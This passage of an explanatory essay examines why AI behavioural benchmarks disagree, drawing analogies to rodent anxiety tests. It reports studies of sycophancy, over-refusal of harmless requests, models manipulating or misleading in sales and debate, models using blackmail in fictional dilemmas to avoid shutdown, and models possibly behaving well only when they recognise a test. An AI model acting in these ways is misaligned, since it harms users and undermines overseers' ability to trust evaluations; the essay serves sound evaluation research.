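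This matters when a company reports an improvement. OpenAI said it had changed GPT-5 to make it less sycophantic, but Ye and colleagues reported that the model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Both reports could be accurate if the changes reduced one behaviour but not another.

### Personality tests and the habit of agreeing

Some researchers give models questionnaires designed for people. The answers can look consistent enough to suggest a personality. But *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) found that most of the differences between models come from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question.

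Questionnaires can reveal the bias if they include items worded in both directions of a trait. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to "I worry about things" and also 4 to "I keep my cool". The first answer suggests an anxious character and the second a calm one. Half the difference between the answers is 0, so the model is at the midpoint on anxiety. The average of the answers is 4, which is one point above the midpoint of 3, so the bias is one point.

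The same logic works for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on the first kind of item should score low on the second, so the two averages should have a negative correlation. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation should be positive. Under Meyer and colleagues' model, bias accounts for a share of

(1 + *ρ*) / 2

of the variation between respondents, where *ρ* is that correlation. For neuroticism, it was −0.82 in nearly 21,000 people and +0.68 in 56 models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. Across five personality traits, the share was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

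The bias also makes bad questionnaires look reliable. When all the items point the same way, a model that always agrees gives highly consistent answers. The usual reliability statistic reached 0.85 to 0.96 on such questionnaires but fell sharply on balanced ones. Tasks with a choice between lotteries had the same problem when the risky option always carried the same label. Larger and commercial models tended to have less bias, but even the most capable ones in the study showed some.

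Rodent tests can have a similar fault. A sluggish mouse may seem anxious or not depending on which side of the light-dark box it starts in. Testing it from both sides would reveal the sluggishness, just as balanced items reveal a habit of agreeing. Repeating the test from only one side would produce the same wrong conclusion more reliably.

Scores on other questionnaires have failed to match what models do in practical tasks. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in related tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to a city.

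Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism (a correlation of 0.47). A general tendency to agree with statements could produce some of this, but it would not easily explain why hostile sexism correlated negatively with valuing fairness, as theory predicts. However, the scores correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with behaviour in the tasks. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a modest positive relationship may have gone undetected. Each prejudice questionnaire also had only one corresponding task. Still, Jung and colleagues' results are a good reason not to accept a low sexism score as evidence that a model will write fair letters.

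### How much can noise explain?

All five explanations for why rodent tests disagree can also apply to AI models, but their relative plausibility changes. The most obvious change is in noise, because a researcher can't repeat a mouse's five minutes in a maze under identical conditions but can give a model the same prompt a thousand times, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the others.

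For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, instead of borrowing a human questionnaire. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The scores were stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs.

People then rated how the same models behaved in ordinary conversations. Across five traits, the correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and these ratings averaged 0.09. For guardedness, which includes caution and refusal, the ratings were reliable enough that the correlation should have been about 0.76 if the self-descriptions and ratings measured the same thing, but it was −0.14. After correction for unreliability, the correlations for four of the five traits were still near zero, while the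 correlation for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71.

Contreras also found that the models' ranking on questions using direct statements was unrelated to their ranking on questions using short scenarios, though both asked about the same tendencies. Repeating the tests more times would not resolve the disagreement, because the scores barely change between runs.

When only a few models are tested, the results still depend partly on which ones were chosen, even if each is run a thousand times. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Across seven models, avoiding harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64 with correctly recognising harmless behaviour, which suggested that safer models raise more false alarms. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

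A result on manipulation has the same weakness. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six models by how much they manipulated others in five environments, including bargaining, sales and debate. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, and they suggest that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. But with only six models, the average across ten pairs of environments would have a standard error of about 0.14 if the true correlations were all zero. Their data are therefore compatible with a modest common tendency, even though they ran 13,590 scenarios.

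### Several dispositions, or one behind a disguise

Zaman and colleagues' result could also reflect differences between the environments. In debate, they measured how far a model arguing for a false claim shifted a jury's opinions, while in sales they measured how often a seller gave false or misleading answers. The debate score depends on skill at persuasion and the sales score mainly on willingness to mislead, so a model that lies readily but persuades poorly would score low in debate and high in sales.

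Zaman and colleagues have better evidence that manipulation comes in more than one form. When tasks gave models a reason to misrepresent what they would do, incentives and permission to manipulate had the largest effects. When tasks gave them a reason to distort facts, the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered more. They predicted the pattern for a sixth environment in advance, and all six models fitted it. However, this evidence concerns the effects of treatments, not individual models. Debate and sales are both in the group where models had a reason to distort facts, yet their rankings of the models had a correlation of −0.54.

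Ye and colleagues cite work in which researchers found separate internal representations for two sycophantic behaviours, agreeing with users and praising them, and altered each without altering the other. Correlations between scores cannot provide this kind of evidence, which favours the idea of several dispositions, at least for these two behaviours.

Some tendencies carry over between settings. *Read and Ignore* (2026) compares how ten models behaved when left to direct themselves, once without any context and once in public service scenarios. The models ranked similarly in both settings by how often they produced something (0.79), but not by how often they read the available records (0.19). Disagreements about sycophancy or manipulation are therefore not enough to conclude that models have no stable dispositions, and Meyer and colleagues also caution against that conclusion.

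Other traits, most likely general capability, could instead be masking a single disposition. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the dominant factor in factor analyses of capability benchmarks often reflects little more than model size. Size affects nearly every score, much as movement does in the plus maze, so it can make scores agree even when there is no common disposition. It can also make them disagree. In Desai and colleagues' data, capable models tended to do well on some safety benchmarks and badly on those for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

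Adjusting for capability is sensible but carries the same risk as adjusting open-arm time for distance walked. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a large study in which bigger models were more persuasive, mostly because they were better at basics such as staying on topic. Researchers should remove that effect when measuring a model's inclination to persuade, but not when estimating how much harm the model could do.

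### Tests that measure something else

Ennaceur and Chazot object that a mouse in a closed arm of the plus maze may simply prefer shelter. Tests of refusal have a similar problem, because a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A high refusal score may therefore reflect a general reluctance to answer rather than good judgement about harm. Testing the same model on harmless requests that sound dangerous helps to distinguish the two.

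A subject that makes no distinctions can still score well on a test. One benchmark in *Safety, or Just Capability?* asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of what an agent did. A rule that called every record unsafe would get 0.69 on the benchmark's usual score, better than five of the 21 models. The sedated mouse that enters one open and one closed arm gets a good score in much the same way. Looking at the separate counts reveals the problem in both cases.

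It is also possible that "sycophancy" or "safety" is only a label for a collection of behaviours. Desai and colleagues give the Apgar score as an example of such a label. A combined safety score could be useful in the same way, but whoever builds it has to decide what to include and how much each part should count. Doctors know what they want to learn about a newborn from the Apgar score. An AI safety score would similarly need a specific use, such as advising patients, and a record of which test results were associated with harm in that use.

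### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers can run experiments on models that would be very difficult with rodents. They can repeat a test almost without limit, present the same problem in several formats, and train copies of one model to have more or less of a disposition. The explanations make different predictions about the results:

| Explanation | Many repeats | Same disposition in several formats | Copies trained to have the disposition |
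|---|---|---|---|
| One disposition with noise | tests converge | tests agree whatever the format | every test detects the change |
| Several dispositions | tests stay apart | each disposition keeps its own ranking across formats | only some tests detect the change |
| One disposition hidden by other traits | tests stay apart | agreement improves once format and capability are balanced | every test detects the change if other traits stay the same |
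| Tests measure something else | scores become stable but remain misleading | agreement follows format or capability | tests miss the change, or respond as much to unrelated training |
| Collection of behaviours | no fixed prediction | no fixed prediction | depends on which behaviours the training changed |

The existing evidence is strongest on repeats and formats, and it counts against noise as the main explanation. Tests that share a format often agree, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement comes from the tests. But most of these studies compare benchmarks that differ in many ways at once. A cleaner experiment would present each situation as a multiple-choice question, an open question and a task with tools, and score all three by the same standard.

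Copies with a known disposition would serve as the reference, as diazepam does in the rodent tests. The models that no longer refuse are an early example. Two of the three in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study were among the four least safe models under every combination of prompts and scorer that they ranked, so the benchmarks evidently detect a drastic loss of refusal.

The limits of the drug evidence apply here too. A benchmark might detect a model that no longer refuses but still rank ordinary models incorrectly. Researchers would need to test it on copies of a model whose disposition had been changed by small as well as large amounts. They would also need to use several kinds of training to make those changes, since a benchmark might respond to a side effect of one method, as the plus maze may respond mainly to drugs that act on GABA.

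### Training for the test

The most informative experiment so far was instead an attempt to remove a bad disposition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model working as an agent could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

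The average rate was 22% before this training. The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples in which an AI did not take the harmful option, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

The next training examples were less like the test. In them, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour in the test as much as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas had, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

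Kutasov and colleagues also used automated audits to look for misbehaviour in a much wider range of situations. Training on advice reduced misbehaviour in these audits, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not. Two versions of a model could therefore have almost the same excellent score on the blackmail test and behave differently in other situations.

If the test and the audits measured a single disposition and differed only by noise, training that nearly eliminated misbehaviour in one should have reduced it in the other. The result shows that a score can fall for reasons specific to the test, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the test-like dilemmas. The model may have acquired a narrow disposition not to do certain things in that kind of story, or it may have learned to recognise such stories.

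The audits are themselves a test, and Anthropic used them to assess its own models. The researchers also tried many sets of training examples and reported that the advice set worked best, which may exaggerate its advantage a little. Neither point explains the main contrast between a large improvement on one test and none on the other.

A commercial model seems to have had the same problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those in that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

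### Where the comparison with rodents breaks down

Researchers can avoid anything like one-trial tolerance within an experiment, because a model brings no memory of one conversation to the next.

However, a model can also gain experience of a test through its training. Benchmarks and papers about them are usually public, and developers train models on public text. A model may therefore have seen the questions, the correct answers and an explanation of the test's purpose before it is first tested. Kearns lists this contamination among the main reasons that benchmark scores can be misleading. Every copy of the model has the same experience, and resetting the model does not remove it.

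A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Kutasov and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using models whose initial training came before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have learned about it. Researchers who test newer models have to write new scenarios or keep old ones secret. Rodent researchers don't have this problem with a maze they have not yet used.

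Models are also not independent. Developers release several sizes of one model, and others adapt them for medicine or finance, so a sample of 53 models may contain far fewer independent cases. Treating each model as a separate case is like counting the males and females of six rat strains as 12 separate cases. Desai and colleagues' models came from 31 families. If the models in each family were almost identical, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be significant, rather than 0.27 for 53 independent models. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated confidence intervals for the correlations.

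Comparing related models also has advantages. Two copies of a model that differ only in one stage of training are more closely matched than any two mice, so any difference between them must come from that stage or from chance. Geneticists need many generations of breeding to produce rats that differ only in a single region of one chromosome.

Finally, a pharmacologist can often work with group averages, but someone deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know about that particular model. In rodent testing, inferences about individual animals have the least support. Ranking models may not help much either, since the safest of ten could still be too dangerous to use, and ten safe models could rank differently on every benchmark because the differences between them are trivial.

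### What a passed test supports

Suppose a model answers 1,000 different prompts from a safety benchmark without failing. If the prompts are a random sample of one kind of situation, the true failure rate in such situations is probably below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million.

Repeating a few prompts gives much less assurance. A researcher who runs ten scenarios 100 times each also has 1,000 runs, but only ten situations. Even if the model passes every run, it could fail in up to about 26% of other situations of the same kind. Because tests on a model are so easy to repeat, a large number of runs can give false assurance. Repeats measure only how consistently the model behaves in one situation, so researchers need new situations to find out how far that behaviour extends.

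The 0.3% also applies only to one version of a model, given prompts like those in the benchmark, in the same format and with the same scoring rule. It doesn't show that the model is unbiased, honest or safe, because the evidence that benchmarks of one disposition agree is too weak to assume that a result on one would hold on another. Gringras reaches a similar conclusion about deployment. The estimated reliability of a combined score from four safety benchmarks was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is far too uncertain to base a release decision on.

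A failed test can be more informative than a passed one. If a model resorts to blackmail in a realistic scenario, it is capable of blackmail under some conditions, whatever it scored on other tests. Someone still has to read the answer, because the scorer may have classed a harmless explanation as harmful. A single failure is also weak evidence of how often others will occur.

A broader claim is reasonable when the model also passes in formats and situations unlike the original test, and its developer can say it did not train the model on similar cases. The evidence is much stronger if copies trained to have the bad disposition fail the same tests. Without such checks, a developer with one good score should report only what the model did, without naming a disposition.
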